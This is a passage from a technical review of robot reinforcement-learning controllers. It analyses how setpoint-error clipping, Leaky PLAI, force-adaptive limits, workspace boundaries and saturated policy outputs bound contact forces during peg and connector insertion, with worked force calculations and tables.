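A limit on setpoint error matters more when software keeps moving the target between policy commands. In *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Liu, Solak and Ajoudani (2026) train a policy to put a peg in a hole by shaping a virtual landscape. Every two seconds, the policy sets 14 numbers that fix the position, strength and width of three attractors in the landscape. The software computes a velocity from the landscape's slope at the peg's current position 100 times a second, and adds up these velocities to move the target.

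If the peg caught on the rim of the hole, a target built up in this way could keep moving. At 0.03 m/s, the speed cap for one of the paper's comparison policies, it would travel 60 mm between two policy decisions. With a spring stiffness of 1,000 N/m, that adds 60 N. Liu and colleagues prevent this windup by keeping the target within a "lead distance" ℓ_max of the measured position. The spring force then cannot exceed ‖K_p‖ℓ_max, where ‖K_p‖ is the largest stiffness in any direction. Because the limit applies to the straight-line distance, the target cannot get farther away by moving along several axes at once, as it can with SERL's separate limits for each axis. Leaky PLAI, a rule from the assembly system IndustReal, deals with a similar accumulation of position steps.

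Liu and colleagues also cap the target's speed at v_max, which gives a more realistic bound on the damping force than SERL's. Their damping term multiplies the difference between the reference velocity and the hand's velocity by a damping coefficient. If contact holds the hand still, the term can add at most the coefficient times v_max. With a coefficient of 63 N·s/m and a v_max of 0.03 m/s, that is 1.9 N, compared with 630 N in SERL's worst case.

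The reward depends on the distance to the goal and on success, with no term for force. In simulation, the peak contact force averaged 9.1 N, comparable to the peaks from three other kinds of policy output. On a real Franka Panda with a force sensor at the wrist, the policy completed all nine insertions, with peak forces from 2.0 to 15.4 N and an average of 9.3 N. It is unclear whether the lead limit kept these forces moderate, because Liu and colleagues give no value for ℓ_max and made no comparison without the limit. The hole was also 3.6 mm wider than the peg, a loose fit compared with an electrical connector.

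### A limit that tightens on contact

A fixed limit on error has to serve two purposes at once. It should be loose enough for the arm to cross free space quickly and tight enough to protect the part when the arm arrives. SHaRe-RL, the connector-assembly system mentioned earlier, replaces the fixed limit with one that depends on the measured force. Stranghöner and colleagues define it as

F_lim = α(|F_meas|) × F_max

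Here F_max is the largest force the controller may ever command, and F_meas is the force sensor's reading. α equals 1 when F_meas is zero and falls as F_meas rises, so the controller can use all of F_max in free space, and the limit shrinks after contact. The limit applies to the commanded force after the spring calculation, so unlike reference clipping, it can be set without knowing the stiffness.

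The measured force depends on the command, and the limit on the next command depends on the measured force. To find out where this loop settles, Stranghöner and colleagues assume a perfectly rigid contact, in which each measured force equals the previous command. If the controller always asks for more than the limit allows, the force on the next cycle is

F_next = α(F) × F_max

The loop settles at a contact force F* where α(F*) × F_max = F*. If F_max is 30 N and the desired contact force is 5 N, α must equal 1/6 when the force is 5 N.

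#### When the limit settles

A fixed point is useful only if small errors die out. Suppose the measured force is slightly above F*. The limit then drops slightly below F*, the next reading is low, the limit rises again, and so on. Each error is the previous one multiplied by the slope of α and by F_max, with its sign reversed. The errors shrink if

|α′(F*)| × F_max < 1

where α′ is the slope of α. Stranghöner and colleagues suggest an exponential curve:

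α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) e^(−F/θ)

The parameter α_min sets the limit's minimum value, and θ, in newtons, sets how quickly the limit falls. Once the designer has chosen F_max, F* and α_min, the requirement that α equal one-sixth at 5 N determines θ.

With α_min = 0.10, θ is 1.92 N. The exponential's slope at 5 N has magnitude (1/6 − 0.10)/1.92, and multiplying this by 30 N gives 1.04, so the condition narrowly fails. With α_min = 0.12, θ is 1.70 N and the result is 0.82, so the condition holds. The table shows the ideal loop from the first cycle of contact, when the sensor still reads zero and the limit is still 30 N.

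| Cycle | Force with α_min = 0.10 | Force with α_min = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 N | 30.0 N |
| 2 | 3.0 N | 3.6 N |
| 3 | 8.7 N | 6.8 N |
| 4 | 3.3 N | 4.1 N |
| 5 | 7.9 N | 6.0 N |
| 6 | 3.5 N | 4.4 N |
| 7 | 7.5 N | 5.6 N |

The force in the right-hand column approaches 5 N. In the left-hand column, which fails the stability condition, it ends up alternating between about 3.9 and 6.6 N. This would make the arm chatter against the part but not crush it, since the force stays far below F_max.

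The first row shows a drawback. The limit cannot tighten until the sensor registers contact, so the full 30 N is available at the moment the arm touches. When contact ends suddenly, as when a connector gives way, the reading falls and the limit rises back towards 30 N just as the resistance disappears. A fixed error limit of 5 mm at 1,000 N/m would hold the spring force to 5 N throughout.

### Tests on a connector

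Stranghöner and colleagues used a UR3e arm with a force sensor in its wrist. Their software sends new force or velocity setpoints 10 times a second. An impedance controller running at 500 Hz turns these into force commands for the robot's own force controller. The adaptive limit caps those commands at 30 N and 10 N·m in free space, falling to 5 N and 0.5 N·m in contact.

In its collision test, SHaRe-RL commanded 20 N straight down against a rigid stop, 20 times. The measured force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N target after 0.303 seconds on average. Once settled, its mean error was 0.004 N, with a standard deviation of 0.37 N. This is much more direct evidence than SERL's position traces, because a sensor recorded the force while the commanded force was four times as high.

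At 500 cycles a second, the ideal loop in the right-hand column of the table would come within 1 N of the target in about a hundredth of a second. The real system took about 150 cycles, or 0.3 seconds, and Stranghöner and colleagues mention measurement noise and smoothing in the controller layers. Their proof of convergence covers the ideal loop, so the test is better evidence of how the real one behaves. The published averages describe how the force settled but omit the height of the initial peak, which matters because a brittle part could break within the first 0.3 seconds.

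They also compared the adaptive limit with a fixed limit on setpoint error, like HIL-SERL's, while a person steered the robot to record demonstrations. With the adaptive limit, 100% of attempts succeeded, in 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 90% in 5.2 seconds with the fixed limit. The failures were timeouts, which fits the free-space calculation above, where a tight limit on error also limits speed. The adaptive limit was therefore faster, but the results don't show whether it was gentler because they include no contact forces for either method. A looser fixed limit might also have closed some of the gap, but with more force.

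The trained SHaRe-RL policy succeeded in 100% of its test trials, against 65% for a HIL-SERL policy. Stranghöner and colleagues attribute this gap to how they divided the task, so it does not show the effect of force limits. In SHaRe-RL, scripted movements handle the approach and the final steps, and the policy controls only sideways motion and rotation about the vertical axis during insertion. HIL-SERL had to learn motion in all six directions.

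Most of the contact force in this insertion is vertical, and under that division an engineer, not the policy, chooses the vertical setpoint. The adaptive limit restrains both that scripted push and any sideways force from the policy. The reward in the main experiments is a classifier's judgement of success, so training ignores force here too, and safe contact depends on the controller.

### The objections to force sensors

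SHaRe-RL weakens Luo and colleagues' objections to force sensors. They argued that a force threshold does not determine how the robot should move, but they assumed that the threshold interrupts the motion. A limit that shrinks smoothly needs no separate plan for what to do next, because the policy keeps sending commands and the controller carries them out with less force.

Sensor noise is small next to a 5 N target, at least on the UR3e, where its standard deviation is 0.37 N. Calibration errors also have little effect on the steady force. With an α_min of 0.12, a sensor that reads 1 N too low would raise the steady force in the ideal loop from 5 N to only about 5.5 N, because the higher force tightens the limit. A 1 N offset has a larger effect in free space, where it would slow the robot by cutting the available force from 30 N to about 18 N. These figures depend on α_min, and Stranghöner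 and colleagues do not report the value they used.

A dead force sensor is a more serious problem. If it reads zero during contact, the limit stays at 30 N. Reference clipping avoids this because it relies only on the joint position sensors, which the arm needs to run at all. An engineer could use both methods, with the fixed limit on setpoint error as a backup that allows somewhat more force than the task needs.

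A force sensor is an added cost for laboratories whose arms lack one, but newer work suggests that an estimate from the joint torques can be enough. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to control an arm without task-specific training. Each decision takes seconds, so a faster layer has to manage contact in between. This layer divides every commanded movement into small increments and checks the force before applying each one. If the force along an axis is above a soft limit and the next increment would add to the load, the layer drops that part of the increment and keeps the rest. An arm pressing too hard on a table can therefore still slide sideways or lift off.

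The model can also change the soft limit during a task, setting it low while searching for a socket and higher to seat the plug. SHaRe-RL's single contact setting of 5 N would be too low to seat the connector that requires 20 N. If the force is checked before every increment, the steady force should exceed the soft limit by at most the increment times the stiffness, which is 1 N for a 1 mm increment at 1,000 N/m.

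On a Franka arm, the system completed all 10 insertion trials, with a median peak force of 18.4 N. On a different arm, it completed 136 of 150 trials across 15 types of connector, and the median peak force averaged 20 N. The Franka supplied only its own torque-based estimates of force, and the controller used the same kind of estimate to limit the force, so an error in that estimate would affect both the control and the measurement.

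## IndustReal: position steps that add up while the arm is blocked

SERL's policies measure each step from the hand's current position, whereas in *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues added each step to the previous setpoint. This made their robot more accurate, because small steps could build up enough force to overcome friction. When an object blocks the arm, however, the force on the object also keeps rising for as long as the policy sends steps in that direction. Tang and colleagues warned of this and designed a limit for it, but did not measure contact forces.

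IndustReal uses a Franka Panda arm to insert pegs, gears and electrical plugs into matching parts with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. Policies trained in simulation run on the real arm without further training. A policy outputs a small change in the hand's position and orientation 60 times a second, and an impedance controller running at 1,000 Hz pulls the hand towards the resulting setpoint. The robot has no force sensor because the researchers wanted to avoid the cost, noise and fragility.

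### Two starting points for a step

Let x be the measured position, x_d the setpoint and a the step that the policy outputs. The usual rule adds the step to the measured position:

x_d(t+1) = x(t) + a(t)

Tang and colleagues replace x(t) with the last setpoint:

x_d(t+1) = x_d(t) + a(t)

IndustReal calls this rule the Policy-Level Action Integrator, or PLAI. It takes one or two lines of code, and an engineer can add it when deploying a trained policy on the real robot. After T commands, the setpoint equals the starting position plus the sum of all T steps. The policy still receives the hand's current position before choosing each step, so it can correct the setpoint.

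### Why the sum is more accurate

The trained policies at first stopped well short of their goals on the real arm, partly because the simulator had included arbitrary friction and damping terms that dissipated energy. After removing those terms, Tang and colleagues traced most of the remaining mismatch to friction in the real joints and imperfect compensation for the arm's weight.

Suppose friction resists the hand with 5 N, the stiffness is 1,000 N/m, and the policy outputs a 1 mm step towards a nearby goal. If the step is added to the hand's current position, it produces a pull of 1 N. The hand doesn't move, so the next command produces the same 1 N. PLAI instead adds each step to the previous target, so the pull grows by 1 N per step and overcomes the friction after five or six steps.

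The same reasoning applies to gravity. *PolicyIK* (2026), which trains a policy to hold an arm's pose to within a millimetre, notes that an arm's weight pulls it slightly away from its setpoint, so holding a pose requires a constant offset between the setpoint and the pose. If each step starts from the measured joint positions, the policy has to produce that offset again with every command, and the arm sags whenever the policy outputs a smaller offset.

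Control engineers call this accumulation integral action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, illustrates the need for it with a wheeled robot climbing a slope. If the controller responds only to the present error, some error must remain to produce a steady driving force, so the robot climbs more slowly than commanded. Summing past errors as well lets the controller supply that force with no error left.

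Tang and colleagues tested PLAI with a policy called Reach, which moves the hand to a goal. They trained it in a simulation without disturbances, then added either joint friction of 0.15 N·m or a gravity error of 0.12 m/s². PLAI kept the final error at about 2 mm in every condition. The error was much larger and more variable when the policy stepped from the measured position, and a conventional controller with an integral term also did worse than PLAI. With random gravity errors of up to 2 m/s², the final error was 1.6 mm for PLAI and 3.5 mm for the conventional controller. The policy that stepped from the measured position often failed to settle under these errors.

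In 20 trials at each of three goals on the real arm, PLAI again ended about 2 mm from the target. Franka's impedance controller, running the same task without a learned policy, ended 4.45 mm away. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, that error corresponds to a pull of about 4.5 N, close to the friction assumed in the example above.

### The force on a blocked arm

After N steps, the spring force under PLAI is

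F(N) = k_p [x_d(0) + a(0) + a(1) + … + a(N−1) − x(N)]

If an object holds the hand at its starting position, x(N) equals x_d(0), so the two cancel and the force is the stiffness times the sum of the steps. If each step is proportional to the remaining distance, so that a = c × (goal − x), the force becomes k_p c times the sum of all past errors, which is the integral term of a conventional controller. In free space, the steps shrink to zero as the hand reaches the goal, and the sum stops growing. When an obstacle blocks the hand, the remaining distance stays the same and the sum keeps growing, which is called windup.

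The published settings for the Reach tests include a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and give a maximum PLAI step of 0.5 mm, assuming policy outputs between −1 and 1. At 60 commands a second, a saturated output moves the setpoint 30 mm per second, so a blocked arm presses with 30 N more each second. For steps from the measured position, Tang and colleagues used a maximum of 10 mm, which limits the force to 10 N however long the contact lasts. These forces and those in the table are calculated from the settings, since no one blocked the arm in the Reach tests. The table's last column adds a 50 mm limit on the setpoint error, which the system used for sideways motion when inserting pegs.

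| Time blocked | 10 mm steps from the measured position | 0.5 mm steps with PLAI | 0.5 mm steps with PLAI and a 50 mm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 10 N | 3 N | 3 N |
| 0.5 s | 10 N | 15 N | 15 N |
| 1 s | 10 N | 30 N | 30 N |
| 2 s | 10 N | 60 N | 50 N |
| 4 s | 10 N | 120 N | 50 N |

PLAI pushes less hard for the first third of a second. After about four and a half seconds without a limit, its force would reach 136 N, the most that the joint torques allow for a downward push in the posture considered earlier. A smaller output slows the rise but doesn't stop it. At a fifth of the largest step, the force grows by 6 N per second until the output falls to zero or reverses.

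Releasing the force also takes time. After two seconds of pushing at the largest step, the setpoint is 60 mm past the surface, and the policy needs another two seconds of full steps in the opposite direction to bring it back. When steps start from the measured position, one command is enough to release the force. If the obstacle gives way before the setpoint is back at the surface, the spring pulls the hand towards a setpoint up to 60 mm away. At 60 mm, the spring stores 1.8 joules, 36 times as much as the same spring stretched by 10 mm.

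PLAI has an advantage over a conventional integral controller when something knocks the arm aside. The conventional controller stores its accumulated error as a force, which keeps acting at the arm's new position even if it is wrong there. PLAI stores the error as a position, so the spring pulls the arm back towards the same setpoint. Tang and colleagues give this as the main difference between the two controllers.

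### How Leaky PLAI limits the gap

To limit windup, Tang and colleagues developed a version called Leaky PLAI. At each command, the software first adds the policy's step to the previous setpoint, as before. It then subtracts the measured position to find the setpoint error. If the error along an axis exceeds a threshold ε, the software cuts it to ε and places the new setpoint that distance from the hand:

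x_d(t+1) = x(t) + clip(x_d(t) + a(t) − x(t), −ε, ε)

The published formula uses a minimum, which would limit only positive errors if taken literally. The version above limits the error in both directions.

Suppose the hand rests against a wall at position zero, ε is 50 mm and the setpoint is 49.8 mm beyond the wall. A step of 0.5 mm would move the setpoint to 50.3 mm, so the software limits it to 50 mm. More steps in that direction leave it there, and with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the force stays at 50 N. The first step in the opposite direction moves the setpoint to 49.5 mm, so the force starts to fall immediately. Bringing the force to zero still takes 100 steps, or 1.7 seconds.

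The name is slightly misleading, because a leaky integrator usually loses some of its stored sum continuously, whereas this rule removes only the excess above the threshold. *Physical AI* lists such a clamp among the standard remedies for windup. Other remedies feed back the difference between the requested and applied input, or make the accumulation depend on the state of the motors. The survey describes windup in motors that have reached their limits. But in an assembly task, contact can stop the arm while the motors are still well below their torque limits, so a remedy that reacts only to those limits would act too late.

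Leaky PLAI is a form of the reference clipping used in SERL, but it runs at the policy's rate, 60 times a second, instead of on every controller cycle. If someone pushed the hand away from the setpoint at 0.1 m/s, the error could exceed the threshold by 1.7 mm before the next command.

The protection depends on both the threshold and the stiffness. The table shows their product for the insertion tasks, calculated from the published values, and the time a blocked arm would take to reach each limit with the largest steps.

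| Part and direction | Stiffness | Threshold | Largest spring force | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, sideways | 1,000 N/m | 50 mm | 50 N | 1.4 s |
| Peg, vertical | 100 N/m | 30 mm | 3 N | 1.3 s |
| Connector, sideways | 1,000 N/m | 40 mm | 40 N | 1.7 s |
| Connector, vertical | 100 N/m | 50 mm | 5 N | 2.1 s |
| Gear, sideways | 300 N/m | 50 mm | 15 N | 1.7 s |
| Gear, vertical | 300 N/m | 50 mm | 15 N | 2.1 s |

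The vertical limits for pegs and connectors are low because the spring is very soft, even though the thresholds themselves are several centimetres. The sideways limit for pegs gives little protection, because in the posture considered earlier the arm's joint torques would already cap a sideways push at about 57 N. The 5 N vertical limit would be too low for the 20 N connector in the earlier examples. However, the robot fully inserted its electrical plugs in 17 of 20 trials, so those plugs apparently needed little steady force.

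*Fabrica* (2025), a two-arm system that assembles objects from several parts, also adds PLAI when it transfers its policies from simulation to the real robot. The policy corrects a planned insertion movement. If the plan keeps adding steps after a part jams, the setpoint error could grow even when the policy's correction is zero. The reward is the negative distance between the part and its goal, so it does not account for force.

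### A force absent from training

IndustReal's insertion reward also has no force term. It measures how closely the plug's shape lines up with its target and adds a bonus for success. Simulated objects can overlap slightly in contact, so a policy can learn to succeed by pushing one part through another. To discourage this, Tang and colleagues exclude any episode in which the overlap exceeds 1 mm and reduce the weight of episodes with smaller overlaps. The rule may also indirectly discourage hard pressing, which usually increases overlap in a simulator, but they did not test its effect on force.

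If an engineer adds PLAI only after training, the reward cannot have favored windup. The policy learned with steps that start from the measured position, where pushing for longer does not increase the force. Adding PLAI changes the effect of the same outputs on the real arm.

The policy also cannot detect the setpoint error from its current inputs, which are the joint angles, the position and orientation of the hand, and an estimate of the target. A hand touching a surface with no setpoint error produces the same inputs as one pressing with a 50 mm error. The insertion policies have a memory that could in principle track past steps, but the reward does not encourage using it to limit force.

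*PolicyIK* also accumulates steps in the setpoint, but it gives the policy the difference between the setpoint and the measured joint positions as an input. This difference multiplied by the joint stiffness is the torque from the spring. The input is meant to improve accuracy, but it would also let a policy learn to relieve a load if its reward penalised one. *ReForce* (2026), which controls a robot hand, accumulates joint commands in the same way and gives its policy the measured and desired force at each fingertip. It clips the accumulated command to a fixed range of joint positions. This doesn't limit the distance between the command and the finger's actual position, so preventing excess force depends on how the policy responds to the force readings.

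The failures on the real arm give a little indirect evidence about contact forces. In the main insertion experiment, the robot inserted parts fully in 100 of 120 trials and at least partly in 110. Slipping in the gripper caused almost all the failures to start an insertion, and wedging caused almost all the incomplete insertions. A part slips when the load on it exceeds the friction of the grip, but the size of that load is unknown. Tang and colleagues suggest a stronger gripper as the remedy, which would also allow more force to reach the part. The FORGE experiments, described below, directly measured forces with IndustReal policies.

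### One-step and multi-step integration compared

Aljalbout and colleagues tested both ways of adding steps in their comparison of 13 kinds of command, or action spaces. For each kind, they ran the best three of five trained policies on the real arm. They call the rule that starts from the measured value one-step integration:

v_d ← v + c a dt

Here v is the measured joint or hand value, v_d is its target, a is the policy's output between −1 and 1, dt is the time between commands, and c sets the largest rate of change. Multi-step integration starts from the previous target:

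v_d ← v_d + c a dt

PLAI applies multi-step integration to the hand's pose. With c at 0.03 m/s and 60 commands a second, the largest step is 0.5 mm, the same as in the Reach tests.

To compare how far the arm lagged behind its commands, the study used the normalized tracking error:

NTE = average of |v_d(t) − v(t+1)| / (v_max − v_min)

The error is the gap between the target and the value the robot reaches one command later, divided by the full range of that value. When a policy commands joint positions, multiplying the error by the range and the joint stiffness gives a torque. For a joint with a 5-radian range, an error of 1% is 0.05 radians. With a stiffness of 100 N·m per radian, the controller's spring applies 5 N·m, enough to push with 10 N at a distance of half a metre. In free space, this torque accelerates the arm or overcomes friction. If an object stops the arm, much of the torque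 goes into pushing on the object.

The next table gives the results for joint positions and joint velocities. A violation is a command that breaks at least one of the robot's motion limits.

| Command | Real success, reaching | Violations, reaching | Real success, pushing | Violations, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute joint position | 6% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| One-step joint position | 86% | 14% | 48% | 98% |
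| Multi-step joint position | 69% | 0% | 36% | 3% |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 0% | 90% | 66% |

Multi-step joint positions almost never exceeded a motion limit, but they had larger tracking errors than one-step positions. Each new target is close to the last one, so the commands are smooth and pass a check on acceleration or jerk even if the target has moved far from the arm.

Aljalbout and colleagues think a large tracking error hurts transfer because simulated and real arms close the gap differently. Their results for hand positions fit this explanation less neatly. Multi-step integration succeeded more often than one-step integration in both reaching (68% against 44%) and pushing (73% against 55%). It was also slightly more accurate in reaching, which agrees with the tests of PLAI. However, Aljalbout and colleagues trained separate policies for each rule, while Tang and colleagues changed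 the rule for a policy they had already trained.

IndustReal suggests reducing tracking error by making the controller stiffer if the task allows. This brings the arm closer to its target in free space. In contact, it increases the torque for any given error, so reducing tracking error this way does not necessarily reduce contact force.

Joint velocity transferred best overall, and the researchers remark that it can produce high interaction forces more easily than position commands. Their controller sums the commanded velocities into a position target. If that sum continues from the previous target, the target keeps moving away from a blocked joint's actual position, as it does under PLAI. The real pushing results leave out direct torque commands because those policies were unsafe to run near the table.

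The study did not measure contact force. Its tracking error is an average over free motion and contact, and for velocity commands it is a velocity error, which the controller's damping converts to torque. The results therefore show which commands leave larger errors for the controller to act on, but not how hard the arm pressed on the box.

### Newer ways of combining steps

A later study, *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026), came closer to observing contact by counting collisions on a real Franka arm. It trained policies that use a wrist camera to pick up or push a small block. Each position step starts from the arm's measured state. Each kind of command had 10 pushing trials of up to 12 seconds. Joint-velocity policies moved the block a median of 0.405 m, with a median of eight collisions. Joint-position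 steps moved it a median of 0.104 m, with a median of no collisions.

Azimi and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to forceful contact with the block's edges. They think the position steps made gentler contact because of the impedance controller, whose stiffness they had reduced to prevent vibration. The limited reach of each step may also have helped by capping the spring force, but the experiment did not separate the two effects. The reward function encouraged moving the block and penalised touching the floor, but had no term for force on the block, so harder pushes could have earned more reward. The researchers counted collisions but did not measure their force, so we can't tell from the comparison whether this happened.

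Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, treat the starting point as a setting to tune:

x_d(t) = α u(t) + β x(t) + (1 − β) x_d(t−1)

u is the output of a policy or a human operator, and α scales it. The step starts from the measured position when β is 1 and from the previous setpoint when β is 0. In a study of remote control, 12 people adjusted α and β by feel for each controller stiffness and damping before pushing a box. For reinforcement learning, software tuned them to find the best-performing policy. Neither method limits contact force, so tuning may produce accumulation whenever accumulation makes the robot easier to control or raises the reward.

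The same work by Bronars and colleagues supports the earlier argument that training can cancel the benefit of a softer controller. They trained a policy on a low-stiffness controller to stay close to a target pose while random forces pushed the arm. The policy learned to resist the pushes stiffly by changing its setpoints. With a different reward, a policy learned to yield even though its controller was stiff.

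Many imitation-learning policies output a chunk, a sequence of future actions, and the steps in it can add up as well. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared steps measured from the previous predicted position with displacements measured from the robot's state at the start of the chunk. The displacements from the start scored about 10% higher on average in three real tasks. Summing the steps also sums their prediction errors. For a chunk of 60 steps, the paper's worst-case bound on the combined error is about 39 times the bound for displacements from the start.

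If each chunk begins from the measured position, windup cannot carry over from one chunk to the next, so a blocked arm's setpoint error is at most the distance the setpoint moves in one chunk. For a one-second chunk that moves the setpoint at 30 mm per second, the error is at most 30 mm, which produces 30 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. Feng and colleagues measured task progress but not force.

Integral action can also enter through software that corrects a policy's commands. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, trained policies to predict how far the hand should actually move. Sending those movements directly as position steps failed in every trial of their cross-robot tasks because the arm fell short. Adding up the steps within each chunk raised success to 45% in a separate test, in which the robot moved a box onto a desk. An adaptive correction reached 94% in the same test. It computes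 the command as

u = W Δp + b

where Δp is the movement the policy predicts. After each command, the software compares the movement that occurred with the one it expected and adjusts W and b. When the researchers made the box heavier, b increased and supplied the extra lift.

If contact stops the arm completely, the published update rule makes each command longer than the last. The observed movement is zero, so W stays the same while b grows by 0.2 × W Δp with every command. If W Δp is 10 mm, each command is 2 mm longer than the one before. At 15 commands a second and a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, this would add 30 N per second, even though each command starts from the measured position. Lee and colleagues tested the correction with heavier loads, different command rates and different controller stiffnesses, but not with a blocked arm.

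## Pressing against an action limit or a workspace boundary

When each step is added to the previous setpoint, the setpoint can keep moving away from a blocked arm unless something limits the setpoint error. Many systems rely on a workspace boundary, usually a box around the task, instead of limiting this error. "Workspace limit" can refer to at least three rules: clipping the setpoint to the box, rejecting a command or stopping the arm at the boundary, and steering the hand back inward. The rules behave alike in free space but produce different forces when an object stops the hand inside the box.

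### Clip, stop or turn back

A clipping rule moves any setpoint outside the workspace box to the nearest point on the box's boundary. *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101* (Kim, Saha and colleagues) quotes the box from one of HIL-SERL's own demonstrations. The box measures 60 by 70 by 80 mm, and its floor is 30 mm below the goal position. If an object stops the hand at the goal while the policy keeps commanding downward, the setpoint can settle on the floor of the box. A controller with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m would then press with 30 N for as long as the commands continue. HIL-SERL avoids this because its controller also clips the setpoint error, the distance between the setpoint and the hand.

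In one simulated task, UniROS, a software framework for training robots, checks every link of the arm against a safety floor and the space a table occupies. If a command would move a link into either, the software rejects the command and penalizes the policy. Rejecting a command does not release a force that already exists, because an impedance controller would keep pulling towards the last setpoint it accepted. A check of the robot's links also misses a part held in the gripper unless someone has added that part to the model.

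Industrial controllers often stop the machine when it crosses a workspace boundary. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Limitation of the work envelope* describes software limits that trigger an emergency stop and an error message when the robot exceeds them. After resetting the error, an operator can move the robot under manual control, and programs can start again once it is back inside. If such a limit relies on the measured position, it won't trigger when a table stops the arm inside the envelope, because the arm never reaches the limit, even if the policy keeps commanding it outward.

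A third approach steers the hand back when a command would take it outside its workspace. Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, trained real seven-joint arms to reach for points and pull open a door. Their policies commanded joint velocities 20 times a second. The software capped each joint's commanded speed, strictly limited its position, and bounded the hand's working area with a sphere. If a command would have taken the hand outside the sphere, the software projected the motion onto the sphere's surface and added a velocity towards the centre.

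This rule also fails when an obstacle is well inside the sphere, because a hand that cannot move never comes near the surface. If the obstacle is between the hand and the centre, the correction could make matters worse by driving the hand into it. Gu and colleagues found their limits sufficient for experiments without contact, but they write that "additional heuristics were required for safety" when there was contact. They do not describe those heuristics in their account of the safety limits. With two robots learning together, the door policy took about two and a half hours to train and then succeeded in 20 consecutive trials. The reward penalised large commands but had no term for force, and the paper reports no contact forces.

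### A box floor below the table

Suppose an engineer sets the floor of the workspace box 10 mm below a tabletop to allow for errors in the table's measured height. The box limits the target position of a point between the fingertips. When the gripper is empty, the fingertips stop at the tabletop but the target can go 10 mm lower, so a stiffness of 1,000 N/m produces a downward force of at most 10 N.

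The gripper then picks up a part that protrudes 40 mm below the fingertips, so the part touches the table when the fingertips are 40 mm above it. The target can still descend to 10 mm below the table, which is 50 mm past the point of contact. The force can therefore reach 50 N, five times the maximum before the gripper picked up the part, although the settings are unchanged. The system has violated no limit, because the hand and the target are both inside the box and the arm is standing still.

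The table shows the steady force if the policy keeps commanding downward motion against a rigid tabletop. It uses the 136 N torque ceiling calculated earlier for a downward push. The last column assumes that the policy repeatedly sends the same absolute target.

| Rule | 10 mm steps from the measured position | 0.5 mm steps from the previous setpoint | Absolute target 300 mm past contact |
|---|---|---|---|
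| Clip the setpoint to the box | 10 N | Rises to 50 N | 50 N |
| Reject setpoints outside the box | 10 N | Rises to about 50 N | Stays at the force from the last accepted setpoint |
| Stop or turn back when the hand leaves the box | 10 N | Rises to 136 N | 136 N |

Clipping and rejection give nearly the same result for small accumulated steps, but rejection can be gentler for a distant absolute target. If the last accepted setpoint was above the table, rejection leaves the arm there, whereas clipping presses the part into the table with 50 N.

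The effect of clipping also depends on which value the software stores. If it stores the unclipped sum and clips only the copy it sends to the controller, windup continues: the stored target keeps moving past the workspace boundary while the sent target stays at it. After four seconds of 0.5 mm steps at 60 commands a second, the stored target would be 120 mm past contact, or 70 mm beyond the boundary. The policy would then have to command full upward steps for 2.3 seconds before the force began to fall.

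Raising the floor by 40 mm while the gripper holds the part would bring the force limit back to 10 N. But the connector from the earlier examples needs a target 20 mm past the point where it stops, so the engineer has to know accurately where it stops. Reference clipping does not depend on the position of the surface.

### Why policies stay at their limits

These calculations assume that the policy keeps commanding the maximum outward action. Trained policies often do, for reasons that have little to do with contact.

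#### Outputs that all have the same effect

Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, analysed training in which the environment clips a policy's output. Let Q(s, u) be the total reward to expect after output u in state s, and let u_max be the upper limit. Everything above the limit has the same effect, so

Q(s, u) = Q(s, u_max) whenever u ≥ u_max

and the same holds below the lower limit. If the limit is 1, outputs of 1.2 and 5 earn the same reward, and nothing in the reward draws the policy back from 5. Fujita and Maeda allow the limits to depend on the state. Their result therefore also covers a workspace box, in which the permitted step shrinks as the target nears the boundary, provided that the state includes the setpoint.

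During training, a policy typically draws each output at random from a normal distribution. Clipping replaces any output beyond the limit with the limit. With a limit of 1, a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 34% of commands equal the limit. If the mean drifts to 3, only about one command in 30,000 falls below the limit. At 10 commands a second, the policy would try a smaller step roughly once every 50 minutes, so it would have little chance to learn that a smaller step would be enough.

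Fujita and Maeda used the equality to reduce the noise in the training signal without changing its average. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) generalised their result and proved a stronger reduction. Neither method changes which commands receive the most reward. Fujita and Maeda also mention a penalty on the output before clipping, which would be larger for an output of 5 than for one of 1.2.

#### Squashed outputs

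Many policies replace the hard clip with tanh, which smoothly maps any number to between −1 and 1. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that one of its policy types often fails to train without tanh because too many outputs are clipped. But tanh is nearly flat towards its ends. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) gives tanh(3) as about 0.995 and tanh(4) as about 0.999, so random variation meant to reveal better commands has almost no effect there. The paper clips the number before applying tanh to address this.

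*Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm HIL-SERL builds on. The slope of tanh was below 0.05 for 46.4% of the policy's sampled outputs. Since the slope is 1 − tanh², those commands had magnitudes above 97% of the limit.

SAC may push commands outward. It adds a bonus for randomness equal to a weight times the negative logarithm of a command's probability density. When the policy becomes confident, the density near its preferred command rises above 1 and the bonus becomes a penalty. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the unweighted bonus is about −1.4 at the centre and −0.3 at 1.5 standard deviations away, so commands farther from the centre are penalised less. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* that this can move the highest-valued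 commands towards the action limit. They replaced the bonus with one that is always positive and bounded, and used it to train real robots, including an arm that pushed a cube. Their evidence concerns learning speed and stability, not contact force.

#### When the extreme command is the best one

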